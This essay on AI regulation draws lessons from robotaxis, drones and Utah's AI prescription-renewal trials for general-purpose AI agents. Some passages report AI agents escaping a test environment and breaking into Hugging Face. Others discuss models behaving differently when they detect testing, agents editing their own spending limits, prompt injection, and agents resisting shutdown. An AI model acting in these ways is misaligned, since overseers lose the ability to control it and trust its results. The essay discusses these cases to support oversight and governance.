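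On July 8, 2026, two weeks before IIHS released its study, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency said emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases" and called the failure a "functional insufficiency", meaning the software can't do something it needs to do even when nothing is broken. It told developers to prioritize the problem and said it would meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

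The letter named no company, but the details pointed toward Waymo, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. A company can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still get in the way of firefighters.

Zoox issued a recall later that month after one of its cars struggled to get through smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Carrier Management reported that robotaxis have also driven around stopped school buses and stopped moving on flooded roads and in busy intersections.

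The letter set no standard that a car could pass or fail. According to NHTSA's accompanying press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency had already begun drafting safety guidance for developers, its first major guidance since 2017. Guidance could list what companies should test, but it would not bind them. In the meantime, NHTSA could publish other rates beside the crash figures, such as minutes of delay to emergency vehicles and illegal passes of school buses per million miles. Fire departments and school districts already record some of these events.

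### Did delay buy safety?

By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If every new driverless car were that safe, a delay that kept them from replacing 100 million miles of human driving would lead to about 310 more injury crashes. That would be a serious harm, and it is the best argument for faster approvals.

But there is no evidence that the delayed cars would have been that safe. GM planned to run the Origin with Cruise's software, and IIHS had no mileage figures from which to calculate Cruise's crash rate. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. If Cruise had been running thousands of Origins by then, the same fault would have been in many more vehicles.

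Despite the delay, Cruise's software was already on the road in cars with steering wheels, which needed no federal exemption. The wait for exemptions mainly held back new vehicle designs and probably had only a modest effect on safety, good or bad. California's permits had a better chance of preventing harm because they controlled whether the software could drive.

A delay is most likely to improve safety when somebody uses the time to look for faults. Zoox carried passengers for free for almost a year before NHTSA let it charge fares, and the smoke problem appeared while the company had only 105 vehicles. NHTSA had GM's first petition for at least 23 months and was no closer to a measure of good driving at the end.

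Delay has a more direct effect on drones, because a company can't fly them beyond the operator's sight until the FAA approves. The delay may have prevented collisions, but it also kept some useful drones on the ground, and it isn't clear from the available figures which effect was larger. Behm testified that the FAA recorded about 93 drone notifications in January 2026, including some in which an aircraft had to swerve, but that total doesn't separate approved flights from illegal ones. To find out whether its caution was worthwhile, the FAA would have to count near misses per flight hour for the operators it has approved.

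## Early waivers of human-operator rules for AI systems outside transport

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs, so software that renews prescriptions faces much the same obstacle as a driverless car. Around the turn of 2026, a chatbot made by Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah under an agreement in which the state promised not to enforce some of its own rules. Fortune (2026) called it the first such program in the United States.

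### How Utah relaxes a rule

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that temporarily waives a state rule for one company. The head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign. In the agreement with Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors.

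Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as the legislature amended it in 2026, a company must show that:

- it has the technical expertise to use the system responsibly
- it has enough money to meet its obligations
- the system offers potentially substantial benefits to consumers that "may outweigh identified risks"
- it has an effective plan to monitor and minimize those risks
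- the scale, scope and length of the trial suit the risks

This test is easier to pass than NHTSA's equal-safety test, since Doctronic did not have to show that its software was as safe as a doctor. In return, the state keeps more control. It must audit the company regularly and can end an agreement at any time for any reason. The law sets no general cap on users, but each agreement must limit how the company uses the system. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by a year each time.

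The law also offers a "joint interpretation agreement", in which the company and the regulators settle how an existing rule applies to an AI system. It serves the same purpose as an NHTSA interpretation letter, but includes safeguards and audits.

### What Doctronic may do

Utah officials and Doctronic signed their agreement on October 23 and 24, 2025, and the state announced it on January 6, 2026. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out its terms. The licensing division promised not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including one that requires a provider to keep medical records and make them available to the patient.

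A renewal works like this:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a Utah-licensed clinician takes over.
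4. The chatbot asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working.
5. If the answers fit its guidelines, the software approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, it passes the case to a physician.

The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a physician at any point and must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

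The original list had about 190 drugs, including lisinopril for blood pressure, sertraline for depression, metformin for diabetes, birth control pills and several blood thinners. It left out injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics.

### Whose name is on the prescription

Unlike NHTSA, which told Google in 2016 that software could be the driver, Utah did not make software the prescriber. Every prescription renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, so there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

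That physician may have had very little to do with the order. Once the trial moves past its first phase, the software can send a renewal straight to the pharmacy under a physician-approved protocol. In the agreement, the licensing division also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on such renewals, as long as the doctor does not deal directly with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". The FAA's drone proposal more accurately reflects who controls the work, because it makes the company responsible.

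Patients can still sue, because the agreement waives none of their legal remedies, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the office and the licensing division that arise from the trial. But the office did not review Doctronic's public terms of service until May 2026, months after patients had begun using the service. It found a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the first clause and barring Doctronic from applying the cap to renewals. The office now prohibits companies in its trials from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves.

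### Phasing out the doctor's review

The agreement reduces human review as cases accumulate. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they check every renewal afterward, and then they review 5 to 10 percent each month. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would sample only 10 percent in the second phase, which is less than the signed agreement requires.)

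Even if physicians found no dangerous errors in 250 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 80. Spread over 190 drugs, 250 cases also average little more than one patient per drug. The office has since changed the threshold to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can advance. This is an improvement, because good results with allergy pills are little evidence of how well the system will handle blood thinners.

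As signed, the agreement also set no required levels for the rates Doctronic had to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software. The office has been stricter with two other companies, Legion Health and Nolla Health. Legion also renews existing prescriptions, and the Utah Department of Commerce published Legion's thresholds. Nolla's system may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it.

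| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the pharmacy gets the order | One physician, first 250 patients (now 250 prescriptions per drug group) | One physician, first 250 requests | Two physicians, hundreds of cases |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | More than 98 percent | At least 95 percent, and no missed safety stops |
| Next phase | Review of every renewal afterward, 1,000 patients | Review of every renewal afterward, 1,000 requests, more than 99 percent agreement | Weekly review afterward |
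| Long-term review | 5 to 10 percent a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10 percent a month |

Doctronic must send the office a monthly report with the number of renewals its software approved and refused, how often physicians agreed, any complaints, and a random sample of cases with the names removed. It must also report any harm to a patient that it learns of, but the agreement sets no deadline. In the trials that allow AI to diagnose, companies have 24 hours to report a severe injury, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case.

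### The first results

In May 2026, the office published results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed 91 percent of the time. In the rest, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases.

The 97 percent figure is biased in the software's favor. As Fierce Healthcare describes the process, the second physician reviewed only the disputed cases, so the second review could not lower the agreement rate. The 91 percent figure is a fairer measure, and it would not meet Legion's 98 percent threshold. The other 9 percent of renewals were not necessarily dangerous, since a doctor may disagree only because they want another blood pressure reading. Doctors also disagree with each other, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare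 AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that they agree with the software about as often as with one another. If that is right, Legion's threshold may be unattainable, unless the two trials count agreement differently.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which is a good reason for the independent evaluation that the state has since begun.

In the other 28 percent of cases, the software declined to renew and referred the patient to a physician. Physicians considered 31 percent of these referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would save patients some trouble, but the software could also wrongly approve renewals that the more cautious version would have referred. The physicians' reviews so far would also cover only a version no longer in use.

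About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the software alone because a physician was still approving every renewal. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

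### The medical board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial after it had started. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew prescriptions without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

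The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and they reminded the board that its role was advisory. The physician review addresses the concern about the current phase but not the concern about later phases, when software would decide first and a doctor would check afterward or not at all. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office.

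In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board, gives the example of a patient on a blood thinner who develops a stomach ulcer. The drug then becomes dangerous, even though the prescription was right when a doctor wrote it. The chatbot asks about new illnesses, but it can only use what the patient knows and chooses to mention.

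Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thought Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The main evidence in Doctronic's proposal was its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81 percent of the time. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-standing prescription is still safe. Doctronic could have run its software on old refill requests and compared its answers with what doctors had decided, without involving any patients.

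Supporters of the trial emphasize access to care. By one estimate, 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and researchers have associated missed medication with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears. Those fears may well explain some of the resistance, but they don't affect whether Smith is right about ulcers.

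### Should the software see the patient's records?

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has picked up, but not reliably lab results, blood pressure readings or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. In its May memorandum, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record or arrange a free video visit before any renewal. It instead recommended that the company only encourage patients to share their record or have a visit, and that it document their reasons for declining.

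The office argued that the health system already tolerates refills based on little information. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. The office conceded that this comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may know them. It also acknowledged that records matter most in treating chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

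The office also argued, less convincingly, that mandatory records were less necessary because the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most, including those that need routine lab monitoring. Yet the same memorandum mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, which was on the list, and proposes that patients have a recent blood test on file to renew chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. A reasonable compromise would be to require test results for drugs like these, but not from patients who only need an allergy spray.

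The doctors' criticism changed the trial. The office proposed that the software ask patients about bruising, bleeding and planned surgery before each renewal of three anti-clotting drugs, and refer anyone who answers "yes" to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also need to see a physician at about 90 days. Doctronic's drug list no longer includes flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, or butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

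### Beyond one state's waiver

Utah can waive only its own rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical technology, while states oversee the people who practice medicine. A chatbot that prescribes seems to fall under both, much as driving software does. Doctronic regards its system as part of medical practice, which would leave its regulation to the state. Some experts think it also needs the FDA's permission, and Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought it. The FDA said it had not authorized any AI chatbot, and it has signaled a hands-off approach.

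The first term of Doctronic's agreement ran to October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office. The state has also approved refill trials by Legion Health and August AI, and it asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 other proposals. It is considering what could replace temporary waivers. One option is to license AI somewhat like a physician, with a supervised "digital residency" and an FDA evaluation in place of medical school. Another is to keep AI permanently under a doctor's oversight.

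In September 2025, the White House science office asked the public to identify federal rules that hinder AI, including rules based on assumptions about human operators. The same month, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers obtain waivers of federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

Such a waiver would not by itself replace Utah's, so a company in Doctronic's position might need one from each level of government, just as a robotaxi company can need both a federal exemption and a state permit. Ten years is also a long time to suspend a rule, compared with Utah's maximum of three. One year may be too short, since Doctronic was still in its first phase after seven months. But a regulator that has watched a system for three years should usually know enough to change the rule or resume enforcing it.

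## Which lessons carry over to general-purpose AI agents

Doctronic's chatbot does only one job, so Utah could list the drugs it may renew. A general-purpose AI agent pursues goals through many steps and tools, so the same product may order steel and rewrite a billing program.

Several people who have followed driverless cars think the lessons apply to AI more widely, though they disagree about what those lessons are. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that agencies should define operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits based on them. Phil Koopman says in the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman* that the lessons go well beyond robotaxis, although he is talking about AI in physical machines. The R Street Institute's *What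 the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* treats the failure of two driverless-car bills in Congress as a warning against holding AI back, since the status quo may be just as risky.

Five lessons from cars and drones might apply to agents:

1. Removing an equipment rule is easier than writing a standard for judgment.
2. Permission can grow in stages, under conditions that the regulator can change.
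3. A named organization has to answer for what the machine does.
4. Prompt, candid reports of failures matter as much as advance testing.
5. Waivers produce evidence, but they don't scale until they become rules.

### An agent that buys, emails and writes code

Suppose a pump manufacturer with 60 employees gives an AI agent access to its purchasing system, a company mailbox and the code that links its stock records to its orders. The agent reorders parts, negotiates with suppliers by email and fixes the code when it breaks. Four ideas from vehicle regulation have rough equivalents in this example.

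| Idea | Robotaxi | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Streets, speeds, hours and weather | Approved suppliers, spending limits, mailboxes and the code it may change |
| Unit count | Vehicles | Total spending and access across all copies |
| Human baseline | Injury crashes per million miles | Corrected orders per thousand, with no obvious measure for email |
| Stop order | Pull over and stay stopped | Start nothing new, then finish or reverse work in progress |

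The manufacturer can enforce parts of this domain more reliably than a robotaxi company can enforce its own, because a payment system can refuse every order above $5,000, whereas a car has to detect that it has started to snow. Email is harder to limit, because even if the agent may write only to approved suppliers, it could promise one of them an exclusive contract. Incoming messages may also contain instructions designed to mislead the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent can edit the purchasing code, it may also be able to change the $5,000 limit, so the limit has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the firm's bank.

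NHTSA's cap of 2,500 exempted vehicles a year also limits the harm a bad design can do. Copies of software cost very little, so a spending limit on each copy of an AI agent doesn't limit the total. If an agent starts 50 copies of itself on a busy morning, each with a $5,000 limit, they could commit $250,000 before anyone checks.

Copies of an agent can also act together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (LawAI, 2026). For the pump manufacturer, a cap on total daily spending would be more useful than a cap on the number of copies.

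Waymo's crash rate is informative because researchers know how far its cars drove and how often people crash over the same distance. A firm could calculate a similar rate from its purchasing ledger, such as how many orders per thousand somebody had to correct. But that rate doesn't reflect the size of the errors. If employees make 10 mistakes per thousand orders at an average cost of $200, their mistakes cost the firm $2 an order. If an AI agent makes only one mistake per thousand orders, at $20,000 each, its mistakes cost the firm $20 an order.

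Beating the human average may not be enough. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, takes seriously the objection that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that cancer would have killed people anyway. Asked about California's rules for driverless cars, Cummings said she didn't think anyone knew what "safe enough" was, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings*.

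The firm can stop an agent in seconds by canceling its passwords, but that could leave a part paid for and never shipped, or a program half rewritten. Self-driving cars have the same problem. Cummings describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise vehicles that had lost contact with their operations center. An agent needs a planned safe state, and any agents it has given work to need to stop too.

The developer of the underlying model could cut off access for everyone, but that would stop every other business using the model. If the firm runs a downloaded copy, the developer can't shut that copy down. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that some agents may be able to resist a shutdown.

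### Required signatures and sensible purchases

NHTSA needed only a modest proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for driverless cars, but it still has no test for whether a car brakes when it should.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person has reviewed its terms. The pump manufacturer's agent can therefore probably commit the company to a purchase, but the act does not set a standard for whether a purchase is sensible.

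The comparison with pedals does not hold where the human step is itself the safeguard. A mirror is useful only to a driver, but a firm that requires a second employee to approve payments above $10,000 does so because the first employee may be careless or dishonest. Dropping that approval because software now does the first employee's job would remove the check. Before removing a requirement for a human signature, a regulator or firm should find out whether the signature was a formality or the only point at which somebody thought about the decision.

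A standard for an agent's judgment would also be harder to write than one for driving. A car has a limited set of maneuvers and its tester can list the common hazards, but nobody can list everything a supplier might write in an email. Testers also struggle to find the limits of a powerful model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

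Another problem is that some models show signs of knowing when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work with OpenAI has shown that this awareness affects how models behave. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model could learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cars by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads, and the equivalent for an agent is to observe it doing real work.

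Secret tests also help, because a developer can't train a model on questions the developer has never seen. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a safety benchmark whose administrators hold back questions, and a testing arrangement that hides the evaluator's prompts from Google. NHTSA can't easily do this, because manufacturers certify their own cars and need to know the tests in advance. A regulator of AI agents would need a law that lets it keep its tests private.

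The lesson does carry over, and the gap between the easy and hard parts is wider for agents than for cars.

### More authority, one stage at a time

Zoox's operational authorization shows that a regulator can permit a service and still keep the power to widen or narrow it. Agents suit this approach well, because much of what they may do is a matter of settings. The pump manufacturer might proceed as follows:

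1. The agent drafts orders, and an employee places them.
2. The agent places orders after an employee approves each one.
3. The agent places orders under $500 with approved suppliers on its own.
4. The agent hands some of the work to other agents, within limits set by the firm.

These stages roughly match the upper four of five levels in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead base their scale on whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, since even a very capable agent can ask before each step.

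Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case," an evidence-backed argument that the agent stays at or below that level. The body would then run its own private tests. Autonomy cases are modeled on safety cases, which researchers have also proposed for the most advanced AI models. Both kinds of case apply only to a stated use, so a certificate for ordering parts would not cover the same agent's work on code.

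*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE driving levels as proof that such scales can anchor regulation. Koopman is less impressed with the levels and prefers to describe "driving modes," according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*. His approach fits the pump manufacturer better, because its agent might reasonably buy printer paper without approval, need approval to buy steel and have no access to the payroll code. A single level for the whole agent would be too strict for buying paper or too lax to protect the payroll code.

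Success at one stage may be poor evidence of how the agent will do at the next. Six months of correct $500 orders don't show how it would handle a supplier who wants to renegotiate a $50,000 contract. The agent or its surroundings may also change in the meantime. Under the scheme that Feng and colleagues propose, a new tool or working environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer has to renew it, with a faster review for minor updates. As an example of a change in surroundings causing trouble, Cummings cites a 2023 crash in which a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because its software had estimated the bus's position from the dimensions of an ordinary one.

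California requires driverless-car companies to get approval for new hours of service but not for new driving software. A similar rule for agents would leave a serious gap, because a developer can replace the model behind a service without the customer changing anything. The pump manufacturer should at least be able to stay on the old version until it has tested the new one on past orders.

Human approval can also become a formality. An employee who has approved 400 correct orders in a row will probably pay little attention to the next one. The firm could include a few deliberately wrong orders to check whether employees are still reading them.

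Gradual expansion has already caught problems that tests missed. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described giving some of its staff a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing pre-deployment tests had not detected. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests.

This lesson carries over, but for developers the first stage has to cover use inside the company. A driverless car does little harm before it leaves the garage, whereas an AI agent can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

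### Who answers for 10,000 valves

The FAA's proposed drone rule would make a company responsible for each flight, and Texas treats the company behind a driverless car as its operator. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith summarizes this idea as "Companies drive vehicles," which his slides for *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI* (2023) present as one way to decide who has authority and who is liable. In an earlier talk, Smith (2019) described an "automated driving provider" that identifies itself to the state, vouches that the vehicle can obey traffic law and acts as its legal driver until a person takes over.

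The same idea would help anyone the agent harms. Suppose the agent orders 10,000 valves instead of 1,000 and tells the supplier that the chief engineer has approved the purchase. The supplier can't collect from software, and fining it would be pointless. Kolt explains that the law usually controls human agents through pay, penalties and reputation, but an AI agent may not value any of these. Programming it to value its own money or freedom could give it interests that conflict with its user's.

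But several companies could share the blame for the valves. One trained the model, another may have built the agent around it, and the pump manufacturer gave the agent access to the purchasing system. A supplier's misleading email might also have contributed. A robotaxi company, by contrast, controls far more of what its cars do. The think tank interface says in a policy brief that lawmakers have yet to clearly adapt the usual standard of "reasonable care" to AI agents, which makes it hard to divide responsibility.

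One answer is to look at who was involved in the agent's work, who supervised it and who could control it directly. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports this approach in a review of legal proposals, but points out that such proposals rely heavily on common law and neglect other legal systems, which matters if the valve supplier is in Germany.

The most practical arrangement is for the pump manufacturer to be liable to outsiders, because it chose the agent's tasks and set its limits. It could then recover its losses from the developer if it proved that a fault in the model caused the harm. Kolt discusses proposals for real-time monitoring, logs of an agent's actions, and identifiers that reveal when an AI agent is involved. Developers can design agents to record everything they do, which makes them easier to investigate than employees.

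The manufacturer would also need to see an agent's test results before it could sensibly take responsibility for the agent, so developers should have to provide them. The 2025 AI Agent Index covered 30 agents and found that most developers share little information about safety, according to *Governance & Regulation*.

Agents therefore need a named organization as much as cars do, but naming only one may not be enough. Smith suggests that centralization may matter more than automation. A fault in a widely used model, like a software error in a robotaxi fleet, could produce similar mistakes at thousands of firms, and only the developer can fix it for all of them.

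### Reports of failures

Cruise lost its California permits for withholding the worst part of a crash, and the state barred Waymo from freeways because of reports of repeated incidents. Aviation has the best record of learning from failures. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) explains that aviation's institutions turn one operator's failure into mandatory changes for everyone else. U.S. airlines had no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years.

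The case for incident reporting may be even stronger for agents, because advance tests are less informative about how they will behave. Sharing the reports would also help other firms. If a forged invoice fools a pump manufacturer's agent, every other firm that uses the same model needs to know.

However, an agent's failure is much easier to miss than a crash. A car crash leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report. If an agent emails a confidential price list to a competitor, people outside the two firms may never find out, and neither firm has much reason to tell them. Even a firm that wanted to report the mistake would have no obvious place to do so.

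So far, state laws cover only the most serious incidents and apply to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

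Nuro had to report crashes of its delivery robots within 24 hours. SB 53 allows 15 days, which is a long time for software that can make the same mistake thousands of times a day. But the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It would not cover an agent sending $250,000 to a fraudster.

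Many of the crashes reported under NHTSA's crash-reporting order are minor, yet the order has still led to recalls, which shows the value of a lower reporting threshold. A similar system for agents could require developers to report any unauthorized access to another company's systems, any attempt to evade monitoring, and financial losses above a set amount. Developers should also report how many tasks their agents performed. Without this number, regulators would struggle to calculate incident rates, as they do with crash rates for companies that don't publish their mileage.

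### Evaluators inside the developers

Illinois has gone further than California and New York. A law signed in July 2026 makes it the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The value of these audits will depend on how much auditors are allowed to see. MINT Research reports that AVERI, an auditing organization founded in January 2026, has defined four levels of assurance.

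Some developers have already given outside evaluators access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving them ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic has no veto over the team's reports.

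Apollo Research explained the need for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Testing at that stage would not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every agent it runs.

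OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work varies considerably:

- Apollo has six people there for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls.
- METR is examining misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scores on its work).
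- Transluce is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot program much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but also concluded that the program fell short of Altman's promise.

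Under the quoted terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how a redaction affects its conclusions.

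In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers move faster. The concern is legitimate, but readers have to take METR's judgment largely on trust. Zoox and Tesla also kept much of their reasoning from the public, but in their case NHTSA could read what they submitted and had the power to act on it.

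Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Evaluators do lack a regulator's powers, so Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is weak. Evaluators may still be worth having, because they can look for problems a regulator wouldn't know to ask about. NHTSA, for example, learned about Zoox's vehicle mainly from written questions and one inspection.

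In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet govern what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way to pay for their work. The law could fill some of these gaps by guaranteeing evaluators access and letting them report serious dangers to a state agency without redactions. The agency could then restrict the company while keeping its trade secrets confidential.

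Prompt and candid reporting is the lesson that transfers best. It mainly requires a reliable record of what happened, which agents can produce more easily than people can. Reporting will work only if someone outside the developer's organization can see that record.

### When there is nothing to waive

The FAA approved more than 5,500 commercial drones through exemptions before Part 107 made most exemption applications unnecessary. It later turned its night-flight waivers into a general rule.

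Agents in licensed professions could take that path. If several states ran refill trials like Utah's and measured the same things, they could eventually agree on which drugs software may renew. But to offer the service nationwide, a company would need each state's approval, and another set of approvals for each profession it entered. As with drones, separate approvals make sense for learning about a new service but not as a permanent system.

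The pump manufacturer can start using the agent tomorrow without a waiver, because no law requires a licensed human to order valves or answer suppliers. Regulators would learn nothing from its experience, since waivers produce evidence only about activities that a rule would otherwise prohibit. This limits the usefulness of waivers much more for agents than for drones, which could not legally fly for business without the FAA's permission.

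Evidence from waivers may also go out of date. An anti-collision light makes any model of drone visible at night, but a year of good results from one AI model is weaker evidence of how its replacement will perform. Developers may release several new models while an agency writes a single rule.

The lesson applies to narrow, repetitive work in regulated fields but not to most of what a general-purpose agent does. However, agencies or legislatures could adopt some general rules without waiting for waivers, because those rules don't depend on how capable the next model is. They could require agents that deal with the public to identify themselves, log consequential actions and have a tested stop function.

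### Adapt existing rules or license developers

People who favor adapting existing rules would leave contracts to commercial law, payments to bank regulators and prescriptions to medical boards. These institutions already know what can go wrong in their fields, while a new AI agency would have to learn it. A medical board, for example, knows why a stomach ulcer matters to a patient on a blood thinner. Cummings' proposal for permits and operating boundaries fits this approach, though she warns that government agencies have too few staff who understand the technology.

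Automated driving, like general-purpose AI, has no single regulator. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes how NHTSA, a trucking agency, the Federal Communications Commission, states and cities each oversee parts of it, which leaves gaps and inconsistencies. But an AI agent can cross such boundaries within a single task. The pump manufacturer's agent might read a forged email, change a line of code and pay a stranger within a minute, and no agency would be responsible for the whole sequence.

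Others want the government to license the developers. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent oversight body license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. The Hugging Face attack supports their case because OpenAI's agents were in an internal test at the time, so no rule about purchasing, medicine or any other use of AI would have applied.

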